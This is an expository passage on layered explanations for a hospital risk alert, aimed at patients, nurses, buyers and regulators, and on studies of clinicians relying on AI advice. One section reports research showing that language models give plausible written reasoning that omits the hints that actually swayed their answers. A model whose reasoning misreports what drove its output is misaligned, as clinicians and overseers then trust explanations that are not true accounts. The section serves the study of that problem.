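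Under the guidance, investigators should have enough recorded data to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident and to identify when communication between the person and the system broke down. This may mean recording voices or images of a workstation. On an aircraft, the memory that holds these records has to survive a crash. Airlines also need records to monitor whether their crews use the system safely, and manufacturers need them to notice when conditions drift away from those they designed for.

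For the hospital alert, the equivalent would be a log of what the screen showed about Mrs Jones, when it showed it, and what the nurse did next. An investigator could not tell from the score alone whether anybody had seen it.

These arrangements are still developing. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. It has also released a further draft of its guidance for comment (EASA, 2026), which covers operations where the human end user is remote or absent. When no end user is present, nobody can receive an explanation during the operation, so much more depends on the engineers, authorities and investigators.

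### Grades of transparency

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, IEEE 7001 (2021), covers five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, incident investigators, and lawyers or other expert advisers in legal proceedings. For each group, it defines levels from 0, meaning no transparency, up to 5.

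For users, level 1 is roughly a manual that explains how the system works in general. Level 2 adds interactive training. At level 3 the user can ask why the system just did what it did, and at level 4 the user can ask what it would do in another situation. At level 5 the system explains itself continuously and adapts to what the user needs.

On the ward, a level 3 system would let the nurse ask why it flagged Mrs Jones, and a level 4 system would let the nurse ask whether it would still flag her if her breathing slowed. The same product can have a high level for investigators and a low one for bystanders, so a buyer can specify a level for each group instead of just asking for "transparency". But the user levels mostly cover how the system behaves, not how often it is right.

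### What each person needs from the hospital alert

The table starts from the decision each person faces.

| Person | Decision | Information needed | Skill needed | Harm if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Whether to agree to tests or a move, or to question them | That a program raised the concern, what staff found at the bedside, what the options are | No technical skill | Agrees without understanding, or never corrects a mistake in the record |
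| Nurse | Whether to check the patient and call a doctor | How often flags are right on this ward, how many patients the alert misses, what changed | Clinical judgement, reading a simple frequency | Ignores real emergencies, or stops watching unflagged patients |
| Doctor | Whether to treat, move or wait | The estimated risk, the readings behind it, the kinds of patient it suits badly | Diagnosis, weighing a risk against other evidence | Sends a patient to intensive care on the flag alone, or dismisses a correct one |
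| Hospital buyer | Whether to buy it, on which wards to use it, where to set the threshold | Error rates for similar patients, each ward's base rate, staff time per flag | Statistics, knowledge of the hospital's work | Buys more alarms than staff can answer |
| Regulator | Whether to allow it, and for what use | Test methods and data, results by patient group, plans for updates | Statistics, medicine, machine learning | An unsafe system reaches many hospitals |
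| Incident investigator | What went wrong and what to change | Logged inputs and outputs, the model version, what staff saw and did | Reconstructing events, with machine-learning help if the model is suspect | The failure happens again, or the wrong person takes the blame |
| Developer | What to fix | The model's internals, its training data, errors reported from wards | Machine learning, with clinical advice | The fault stays in the system |

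Only the last three rows require knowledge of machine learning. The buyer doesn't need it, but does need a fair amount of statistics. In the earlier example, 2% of 10,000 patients deteriorate and the alert produces 1,140 flags. If each bedside check takes ten minutes, checking every flag would take 190 hours, or about 71 minutes for each of the 160 deteriorating patients found. Among 10,000 sicker patients, of whom 10% deteriorate, the same alert would produce 1,700 flags. Checking those would take 283 hours, but only about 21 minutes for each of the 800 deteriorating patients found. The buyer can't get the time per patient found from the seller's brochure, because it depends on the hospital's own patients.

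EASA (2026), in a paper for aviation authorities, suggests asking applicants what their system should *not* be used for. Hospital buyers could benefit from asking the same question. An alert that works on adult wards may not work for children, and a nurse would struggle to discover this alone.

The investigator's row also matters to the nurse. Langer and colleagues point out that someone who acts on a wrong output may have had no way of knowing it was wrong. Without a record of what the nurse could see, it is easy to blame the nurse.

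### When one person's information causes another's problem

Some information about how a system scores people stops being useful once those people have it. Tomsett and colleagues mention lenders who worry that applicants who understand a scoring system too well will game it. Langer and colleagues give the example of a job applicant who asks why they scored badly on a selection test. The answer might let later applicants score well without being any better at the job.

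How serious gaming is depends on what the system measures. If a lender's model rewards people for paying off their credit cards, applicants who learn this and do it have probably become safer borrowers, and the lender has lost little. If the model rewards people for applying from an expensive phone, applicants can borrow one without becoming any safer to lend to. So a fear of gaming is sometimes a sign that the model relies on weak evidence. In a hospital, a nurse who noticed that certain words in the notes raise an alert's score might use them to get a doctor to come sooner. One compromise is to tell people the main reasons for their own result and show the full scoring method only to auditors.

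An AI system's owner can protect its trade secrets and still tell most people what they need to know. Tomsett and colleagues expect the owner to decide who sees what, and suggest that owners might limit outsiders' view of the internals to protect their intellectual property. Patients, nurses and doctors don't need to see the internals. They and the buyer need error rates, which a competitor could not use to copy the model, so a seller who calls its false-alarm rate a trade secret is protecting its sales more than its invention. Regulators and investigators sometimes need to look inside, but they can do so in confidence.

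Privacy is harder to protect because some of the easiest explanations to understand use other people's data. Suresh and colleagues suggest explaining by example, so that people can see themselves in the data. It might help a doctor to see three earlier patients with readings like Mrs Jones's and what became of them. Tomsett and colleagues warn that explanations by analogy can reveal personal data. Removing names is not always enough, because in a small town an age, a rare disease and a month of admission may identify somebody. Averages over many similar patients are safer, though less vivid. Logs raise the same problem for staff, since a record detailed enough to reconstruct an accident would also let a manager watch a nurse all day. EASA limits its accident-recording guidance to official safety investigations, which aim to prevent future accidents rather than establish who was responsible.

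Detail also takes time to read, and the nurse may have six other patients. Fennedy and colleagues note that in two earlier studies air traffic controllers preferred a version of a tool that gave no explanation. One reason may be that explanations often include details that matter little to the work. Zhang and colleagues interviewed a pilot who described glancing at the hydraulic pressure to check that it was in the green range, without caring whether it was 260 or 280 bar.

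People in a hurry and people who want detail often need an explanation at different times. The controllers in Fennedy and colleagues' interviews wanted explanations most for reports, which they write after the traffic has passed. A hospital could likewise show the nurse one line and keep the rest for the doctor's morning round or for an inquiry. The full explanation shown later has to be the one the system produced at the time, or an exact reconstruction of it. Tomsett and colleagues warn that reconstruction could take a lot of resources for a system that keeps learning, because the model may have changed since it flagged Mrs Jones.

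## How is a layered explanation built?

A layered explanation opens with a short statement and lets each reader go on to more detail as needed. The approach is older than AI explanations and has roots in privacy law and software design.

European law required organisations to tell people so much about how their data was used that few people read the notices. In 2004 the European Union's data protection authorities recommended splitting each notice into three layers: a short notice giving the organisation's name and purposes, a condensed notice, and a full notice containing everything the law required. Only the three together had to meet the legal standard. In 2018 the authorities added that the top layer should include whatever would affect people most or surprise them. A hospital alert that showed only a red flag would not meet that recommendation, because few people guess that six in seven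 flags are false alarms.

Software designers use a similar technique called progressive disclosure, in which a program shows the common options first and the rest on request. In an early test, Carroll and Carrithers (1984) gave beginners a word processor with the advanced functions switched off. These beginners got started faster than those who had the complete program.

In *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) tested different amounts of explanation. They built the E-meter, a web page where people write about an experience while a program estimates how positive or negative the writing is. The program uses weights for 600 words, which it learned from 6,249 diary entries whose writers had rated their own moods. Its estimates are off by about 16 points out of 100 on average. One version showed only a gauge that filled and turned green for positive writing, or emptied and turned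 red for negative writing. The other also coloured each word by its weight, so people could see where the estimate came from.

In the first study, 100 people used both versions, half starting with each. They expected the word-by-word version to perform better, but changed their minds after using it. Their comments suggest that the colours distracted them and disrupted their simple idea of how the program worked. (For example, a program that weighs words one at a time would colour "happy" green in "not happy at all".) After a second study, Springer and Whittaker concluded that people may do best with simplified feedback at first and the detail later.

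Part of the reported benefit comes from hiding possible errors. This is fairly harmless in the E-meter because people know their own moods and can tell when the gauge is wrong. A nurse can't check a risk estimate that way, so if hiding mistakes makes nurses like an alert more, they may rely on it too much. Hospitals would do better to copy the E-meter's order, giving the short version first, but not hide possible errors.

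There is also a psychological reason for this order. Springer and Whittaker cite research suggesting that people judge a system by simple cues until it does something unexpected, and only then look carefully, which is when they need the lower layers. Few systems work like this yet. Earlier reviews cited by Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* found that most explanations were still static, so users could not open further detail or ask questions.

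### The reasons for one flag

Suppose the hospital alert is a simple additive model, which starts from a typical patient and adds or subtracts something for each reading. It works in log-odds. For a risk *p*, the log-odds are

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A typical patient on the ward has log-odds of −3.9, which is a risk of about 2%. Mrs Jones differs from that patient in three ways. (Lactate is a blood value that often rises in severe illness.)

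| Reading | Mrs Jones | Typical patient | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 26 a minute | 18 a minute | 0.15 per breath | +1.2 |
| Lactate | 3.2 mmol/L | 1.0 mmol/L | 0.5 per mmol/L | +1.1 |
| Age | 78 | 68 | 0.03 per year | +0.3 |

Her total is −3.9 + 1.2 + 1.1 + 0.3 = −1.3. Converting back,

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^1.3) ≈ 21%

The last column is a feature attribution, which assigns each input a share in producing this output. In an additive model, the shares are the terms of the sum. The term for her breathing rate multiplies the odds by about 3.3, the one for her lactate by 3.0 and the one for her age by 1.35.

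Few nurses think in log-odds, so a designer will want to say how many percentage points each reading added to the risk. But that number depends on the order in which the model adds the readings. If it adds breathing rate first, the risk rises 4.3 points, from 2.0% to 6.3%. If it adds breathing rate last, the risk rises 13.8 points, from 7.6% to 21.4%. Breathing rate looks about three times as important in the second case, even though the reading and its weight are the same.

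SHAP, a popular method that Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, deals with this by averaging over every possible order. Three readings have six orders, and the averages here are 8.8 points for breathing rate, 8.2 for lactate and 2.4 for age, which add up to the full rise of 19.4 points. SHAP can also divide up the output of a model that isn't additive, like the boosted trees in eCARTv5. For instance, a model might add 0.6 to the log-odds only when breathing rate and lactate are both high. SHAP would give each of them 0.3, and the reader could not tell from those shares that the 0.6 depends on the combination.

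An attribution also depends on whom the patient is compared with. On a ward for lung disease, where the typical patient breathes 24 times a minute, the starting point would be −3.0 and Mrs Jones's breathing would add only 0.3. Her risk would still be 21%, but breathing would tie with age instead of being the main reason. Neither explanation is wrong, so a screen that shows "mainly because of fast breathing" should also state what counts as normal, at least in the next layer down.

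### What would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have led to a different output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed these explanations for automated decisions in 2017, partly because a person can use them without learning how the model works.

Suppose the alert flags anyone with a risk of 10% or more, which is −2.2 in log-odds. Mrs Jones's score is 0.9 above that. If her breathing rate had been 20 instead of 26, her risk would have been just under 10%, too low to be flagged. A lactate of 1.4 would have had the same effect. So would being 48 years old, but knowing that is no use to anyone. Somebody has to choose which of these to show, and the choice affects what the reader thinks the problem is.

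The bigger danger is that people read a counterfactual as advice. A strong sedative might slow Mrs Jones's breathing to 20 and stop the flag while making her worse. The counterfactual describes what would change the score, which is only a sign of her condition. For a loan applicant, the score and the underlying risk are often more closely linked, because paying off a debt may also make default less likely.

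The system can also show similar cases. It might find the 50 past patients whose readings were closest to Mrs Jones's and report that 11 of them deteriorated. This is easy to understand and roughly agrees with the 21%, although with only 50 patients the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 35%. Smaller samples are even less reliable. If the risk is 21%, there is a nearly 50% chance that none of three such patients deteriorated.

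Similarity between patients is usually measured on the model's own inputs, so a patient who is breathing fast because of pneumonia may look the same as one who has just walked back from the bathroom. The past patients also received treatment, so their outcomes don't show what would happen to Mrs Jones if the staff did nothing.

Bello, Bello and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Explainability in Context* that no explanation method suits every case, partly because different methods answer different questions. Attributions address why the system gave a particular output, and counterfactuals address what would have changed it. Neither gives the alert's error rate, so a layered explanation also needs a test record.

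### Five layers for Mrs Jones

The hospital could use these pieces to write the following. The range in the first row assumes a margin of error of 0.4 in the log-odds.

| Layer | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Result | About 1 in 5 patients with this score die or move to intensive care within 24 hours (likely range 15–29%). | The reasons, and how the alert has performed |
| Main reasons | Mainly fast breathing (26 a minute) and raised lactate (3.2). Age adds a little. | The size of each share, the comparison patient, the medical cause |
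| What would change it | At a breathing rate of 20, with other readings the same, there would be no flag. This is not treatment advice. Of 50 similar past patients, 11 deteriorated. | Other changes with the same effect, how the system chose the 50, what treatment they had |
| Test record and limits | On this ward, 14% of flagged patients deteriorated. The alert missed 20% of patients who did. Nobody has tested it on children. | Results by patient group, the size and dates of the test |
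| Technical record | Model version, weights, every input with its time, training data, full test results | Anything nobody recorded, such as how Mrs Jones looked |

The first row gives 21% and the fourth 14%. Both can be right, because 14% is the average for all flagged patients and Mrs Jones's readings are worse than average. A designer who puts both on one screen without explaining the difference will confuse people.

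A sensible test for leaving a detail out of the top layer is whether the reader would act the same after seeing it in the layer below. In the earlier example, the threshold was 3% for a bedside check and 40% for a move to intensive care. The whole range from 15% to 29% lies between the two, so the nurse should check Mrs Jones and not move her on the score alone. The exact share due to her age changes neither decision, so the top layer can leave it out.

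The reasons can make a difference because the nurse has information that the model lacks. Suppose somebody counted Mrs Jones's breaths just after she had climbed the stairs. If her usual rate is 18, the score should not include the 1.2 for breathing, and her risk is 7.6%. She is still worth a quick look, but she would not have triggered the alert. The nurse can work out that the score is too high without knowing any of the weights, as long as the screen shows the breathing rate and that it affected the score.

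By the same test, some details need to move to a higher layer for some patients. The warning "Nobody has tested it on children" can sit in the fourth layer when the patient is Mrs Jones, but it belongs in the first line when the patient is a 14-year-old on an adult ward. A fixed layout would leave it three clicks down in both cases.

### Model cards and the American rule

The test record usually comes from a document about the whole model. In 2019 Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the model card, a short standard record of what a model is for, what data its developers trained and tested it on, and how well it performs for different groups. One of their example cards lists error rates by age and gender for a program that detects smiles in photographs. Model cards are now common, though their quality depends on who writes them.

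The United States made something similar a legal requirement. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the certification programme for electronic health records, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users access to 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the rule, these covered who built the tool and who paid for it, its intended use, its known risks, the data behind it, its performance, and plans for monitoring it. HIMSS's *Decision Support Interventions Criterion for Certified Health IT* (2023), a fact sheet from a health-technology association, describes a layered design in which the attributes had to be in plain language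 and software could display them directly, behind a further click or through a link.

This requirement is about to end. ONC's proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have dropped 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and removed the model-card requirements completely. The final rule drops only 14 criteria but still removes the model-card requirements. Its main effective date is 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. Developers will also no longer have to show certifiers how they manage the risks of these tools, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026).

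Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that, at the proposal stage, the office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness. According to Nonalgorithmic, the office's final reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, compliance costs discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and for anti-discrimination rules. A large majority of public commenters opposed the removal. Some argued that the main readers had always been the hospital teams that buy tools and oversee their safety, not clinicians at the bedside.

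The commenters have the stronger argument. Few people open the lower layers of any layered explanation, so counting clicks at the bedside can't show whether a document is useless or is needed by a few important people. A buyer may read the test record once and use it to decide for thousands of patients. The office has a point about cost, though, since a buyer could get the same information in a file instead of on the nurse's screen. The final rule requires neither the file nor the on-screen version. Hospitals can still ask for the attributes in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, but a small hospital may have trouble getting a large supplier to agree. Nonalgorithmic also notes that many of these tools fall outside the Food and Drug Administration's device review.

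### One explanation, several readers

Writing every layer for every kind of reader takes a lot of work, and since 2025 several research groups have proposed having language models do it. Bello and colleagues divide the job into three levels. The first produces an explanation that matches the model and uses knowledge of the field. The second lets human experts refine that explanation, and the third uses a language model to rewrite the result in everyday language for non-experts.

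In *Who Are You Explaining To?*, Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) built and tested a system of this kind, called XstrAI. It starts with a fixed record of one prediction, which holds the patient's readings, the model's output and the SHAP value of each reading. One language model plans an explanation for a patient, a clinician or a data scientist. A second writes it, and a third compares the text with the record and can send it back up to twice. The texts for all three audiences are based on the same record, so any differences between the texts come from the writing.

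Musicco and colleagues tested XstrAI on diabetes and stroke predictions for 208 people and compared it with 11 simpler set-ups. Three other language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1, judged the texts. They matched every text to its intended reader, compared with the third expected from guessing. They ranked XstrAI's texts first for patients and clinicians, but for data scientists they ranked higher the output of a single prompt, which contained more numbers. The judges agreed fairly well on texts for patients and data scientists but poorly on texts for clinicians.

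Fifteen people also rated the texts written for their own group, five in each. On a five-point scale, the clinicians gave 4.7 for how well they understood the factors behind the prediction and 4.1 for whether the text increased their trust. The lay readers gave 4.2 and 3.0. These are ratings of how the texts felt to read, from very few people, and nobody tested whether the readers had understood correctly. (Whether explanations lead to better decisions is the subject of the next section.)

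The patient texts score about 12 on a standard readability formula, roughly the level of the last year of an American high school. They are easier to read than the clinician texts, which score 17, but still hard for many patients. Short texts can also be hard to read. Explingo, an earlier system that writes one text for everybody, produced texts that averaged 38 words but scored above 15.

Writing a separate text for each audience again uses a person's role to judge what they know, so Mrs Jones would get the patient's text whatever her background. In a layered explanation, she could start with the plain version and continue to the more detailed ones. The two approaches combine easily if everyone can read every text and a person's role only decides which one appears first.

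### When the clear version is wrong

A faithful explanation correctly reports what influenced the output. Each layer is rewritten from something below it, and each rewrite can introduce errors that a reader of the top layer cannot notice.

In an example from Musicco and colleagues, a draft for a patient listed the main factors under a heading about why the model had predicted a stroke. Two of them, high blood pressure and gender, had pushed the prediction away from stroke. The draft was clear and all the factors were real, but the heading misstated the effect of these two. The reviewing model detected the error and sent the text back.

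XstrAI did not catch every error. Musicco and colleagues had another language model read the finished texts and work out whether each factor had raised or lowered the prediction. Its answers matched the record almost perfectly for texts written for clinicians and data scientists, but only about 70% of the time for XstrAI's patient texts, compared with 99% for patient texts from a single prompt. Vague wording may explain some of the gap, since the planning step favours language that won't alarm patients. The judges still ranked XstrAI's patient texts above those from the single prompt, so a text can be clear and well suited to its reader without being more accurate.

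Some of the changes are deliberate. The patient texts list factors that a person can change, such as body mass index, an average of 0.6 places higher, and factors such as age 0.3 places lower. This may well be kind and useful, but a patient who assumes that the first reason is the biggest will overestimate how much losing weight would change the prediction. Putting "things you can change" in a separate list would avoid that.

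A text can also report a model's output faithfully and still be wrong, because the output itself may need correcting. To train the stroke model, Musicco and colleagues discarded most of the people who had not had a stroke, until the two groups were the same size. In the original data, only about 5% of people had had one. An output of 50% from the balanced data therefore corresponds to a risk of roughly 5% in the original group, and a text that presented it as a 50% risk would overstate the risk about tenfold. To find this error, somebody has to compare the output with what happens to real patients, because the text and the output would agree.

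Checking the text against the model is easy, at least for the additive alert. If the screen lists fast breathing as a reason for the alert, an engineer can set the breathing rate to 18, rerun the model and see the log-odds fall by 1.2. A hospital can also have software copy the numbers and the words "raised" and "lowered" straight from the record, so the language model writes only the sentences around them.

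### Is a model's written reasoning a true account?

A layered explanation is harder to build when a language model makes the prediction itself and then gives its reasons. Suppose the hospital replaced the additive alert with a model that reads Mrs Jones's notes and writes a paragraph ending in "high risk". The paragraph looks like one of the middle layers, but there is no list of weights underneath to compare it with.

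Researchers test a model's written reasoning by adding a cue that should not affect the answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with misleading cues. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was option A. In another, the user suggested a wrong answer. The cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models' written reasoning almost never mentioned the cue and gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer.

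Models trained to reason at length before answering do somewhat better. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. They looked at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, which suggests the hint had influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models have since replaced the four models tested, and their rates may differ.

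These tests can show that an explanation is unfaithful, but passing them is weaker evidence that it is faithful. Even if a model's explanations always mention a professor's hint when it affected the answer, they may omit another influence that nobody tested for. Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful. If the paragraph about Mrs Jones includes a correct observation that her lactate has doubled since the morning, the doctor can check the laboratory result and act on it, even if it didn't affect the model's answer. But the doctor shouldn't assume that a normal lactate would have changed that answer.

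A hospital using such a model could run the same kind of test on its own cases. It could change one detail in a set of old notes, such as the lactate level, the patient's ethnicity or a colleague's remark that the patient "looks fine", and see whether the risk score changes and whether the written reasons change with it. If the remark lowers the score but never appears in the reasons, the hospital should not present those reasons to its staff as the cause of the score.

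## Do people with more technical skill make better use of explanations?

A faithful, well-written explanation can still have no effect on what the reader does. To test for an effect, researchers give people cases with known answers and show them an AI system's advice, with or without an explanation. Some of the advice is wrong, often on purpose.

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of how well people use explanations. Someone who accepts everything from a system that is right 90% of the time will score 90% without understanding anything. Many studies therefore also count how often people who start out wrong accept correct advice and how often people who start out right reject incorrect advice, since appropriate reliance requires both. An explanation that only makes advice more persuasive will lead people to accept more of both the correct and the incorrect advice.

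### Professionals working with language models

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw a language model's answer and the guidelines, textbooks and case reports it cited, and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven improved and one got worse.

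The citations helped when the model was right and did harm when it was wrong. Physicians who started with a wrong answer switched to the model's correct one 77% of the time if they thought at least one citation supported it, and 34% if they thought none did. Physicians who started with the right answer resisted the model's wrong one in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support for it, but in only 8 of 23 when they saw some.

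Paying attention to the citations was reasonable, because the model was right on 93% of the questions where most raters saw support for its answer and on 66% of the others. But people find it very hard to reject a wrong answer with a good-looking source. These counts are small, and the supportive citations weren't assigned at random, so the wrong answers that seemed to have support may also have been more plausible in themselves.

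*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with scans. One group worked alone. The others saw either GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

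Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists catch GPT-4's mistakes, but their figures only weakly support this. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning still gave its diagnosis 30% of the time, compared with 25–31% for those who saw only the diagnosis. Those who saw the list of five gave GPT-4's wrong first choice 63–80% of the time. GPT-4 was also right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, instead of 15. On cases where its output was equally good in every format, the reasoning made no significant difference.

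Technical skill seemed to matter little in this trial. The step-by-step format tended to work best both for the 56 radiologists who rated their IT skills as very good and for the 43 who did not. The same was true for radiologists with more than 12 years' experience and for those with less. But each format had only 23 to 30 radiologists even before they were divided by skill or experience, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference.

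Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, found that written reasons did not improve accuracy. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, with advice from GPT-4 that was right on 16 of every 20 items. On the items where GPT-4 was wrong, tutors made the wrong judgement 66% of the time when they saw only its verdict and 75% when they also saw written reasons. For lay people the figures were 76% and 80%. People also took four or five seconds longer on each item when it came with written reasons.

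With every kind of explanation, both groups averaged below the 80% they would have scored by always agreeing with GPT-4. The tutors did slightly worse than the lay people because they overrode more of its correct advice. This is weak evidence against expertise, because the tutors had no measurable advantage at this task to begin with. Without any advice, they had scored 70% and the lay people 71%.

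### Earlier doubts about explanations

Experiments had given reasons for doubt several years earlier. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and only some people saw its weights. Those who saw the weights of the two-fact model were better at predicting its prices, but they didn't follow it more closely. People who saw the weights were also worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at.

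Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether a person and an AI system together could do better than either alone on tasks at which the two were about equally good: judging whether reviews were positive or negative, and answering law school entrance test questions. The teams did do better, but explanations added nothing to the improvement. They made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether or not it was right.

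In a medical version of this experiment that was larger than most, Jabbour and colleagues (2023, *JAMA*) showed 457 hospital clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute breathing failure. The clinicians diagnosed 73% of cases correctly without help. Advice from an ordinary model raised this by 2.9 points, or by 4.4 points if heat maps showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. Advice from a deliberately biased model, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

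Explanations can also contain errors. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of language models that give medical second opinions, cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians agree more with the suggested diagnoses, even though a fair number of the explanations were faulty.

### Knowledge of machine learning

If these people lacked the training to read the explanations, data scientists should do much better. Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), gave 11 data scientists and machine-learning researchers at a large technology company a model that predicts whether someone earns over $50,000. It came with charts of how much each input contributed to the prediction.

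The researchers had tampered with the data. For example, they changed the ages of a tenth of the high earners to 38, so that being 38 looked like a strong sign of a high income. Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything odd. One participant commented on the spike at 38: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, the participants found 2.5 of the six problems in the exercise but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

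Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, all of whom had access to a tutorial. Only about 6% could accurately describe the score on a chart explaining a single prediction, and over half didn't understand it at all. About half saw charts with rearranged labels, which made the least important inputs look like the most important. These people had less confidence in the model, but on average they still thought it was ready for use.

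Participants who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to put the model into use. Kaur and colleagues had not planned this analysis, however, and the link between experience and scepticism was fairly weak. There were also exceptions. A participant with two months' experience worried about the unusual result for people in their late thirties, while one with four years' experience looked at the rearranged charts and saw no sign of a problem.

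Training in AI can also make people too impressed by technical-looking output. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) compared 96 students on a university AI course with 83 people who had no background in AI or programming. Everyone watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. The robots moved identically, but one gave reasons for its moves in plain English, one just announced each move, and one displayed unlabelled numbers.

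The numbers came from the robot's estimates of how good each possible move was. The students had already taken exams on the technique behind them, but nobody watching knew what the numbers were or which move each one belonged to. Both groups generally put the robot that gave reasons in first place. The students' odds of ranking the numbers robot higher were about twice those of people without an AI background, and the students rated it as more intelligent than the robot that announced its moves. Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups put unwarranted faith in numbers, and that the students did so more. However, they measured impressions of the robots and did not test whether anyone made worse decisions as a result.

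Machine-learning knowledge therefore seems to help people read charts made for developers, but less than one might hope. Neither study tested whether this knowledge helps people make decisions about patients or loans.

### Knowledge of the field

The evidence on field knowledge is more direct, because several studies have measured how experts and non-experts respond to wrong advice. In *Do as AI Say* (2021), Gaube and colleagues showed chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with advice labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human radiologist. Wrong advice made both groups less accurate, whichever label it carried, though more of the radiologists rejected it every time. Unlike the other physicians, the radiologists also rated the advice as lower in quality when they believed it came from AI.

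Experience matters even among specialists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

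When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well, so a hospital that tested its staff only on such cases might conclude that experience was unnecessary. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got over half of those mammograms wrong. The radiologists saw no explanations, so the results concern how well they resist bad advice in general.

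In 2023, Gaube and colleagues ran another X-ray study, this time with advice that was always correct. Marks on the image showing where to look helped physicians outside radiology considerably more than they helped radiologists. The experiment did not test how misplaced marks would affect either group.

People with little field knowledge thus gain a lot from good advice and lose a lot from bad advice. Their performance depends mostly on the quality of the system, which they are poorly placed to judge. This supports the view that someone else should test the system. It also means that a non-expert who nominally supervises an AI system may add very little safety.

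Skilled people can do well with a good tool. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists examined samples with and without AI. Across 5,264 readings with AI, the pathologists corrected 477 diagnoses that they had got wrong without it. The AI was wrong in 120 readings (2.3%), and 12 of these errors misled a pathologist under the trial's strict definition. Much of this success comes from the AI's low error rate, though it helps that the pathologists could do the job without it.

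Field knowledge doesn't protect people from trusting a system too much. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports an online experiment in which dermatologists who trusted the system more were more likely to accept its correct advice but less likely to resist its wrong advice. The citations in Chanda and colleagues' study had much the same pattern. A designer who reports only that an explanation increased trust leaves out the important part of the result, which is whether people accepted correct advice and resisted wrong advice.

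### Does a short course help?

A course in AI takes much less time to provide than years of clinical experience. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, which about 70% of them consulted, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice on three cases. These physicians scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those with unaltered advice, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment.

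So 20 hours of training did not fully protect physicians from bad advice. The course may still have helped, because untrained physicians might have done even worse, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (2025) reports a second trial from Pakistan, in which physicians with access to a language model scored 71.4% and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. An American trial from 2024, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, found almost no benefit from access, with scores of 76% and 74%. The Pakistani trial does not show whether training caused the larger benefit, because both of its groups had taken the course. Its physicians without a model also scored much lower than the Americans without one, which left far more room to improve.

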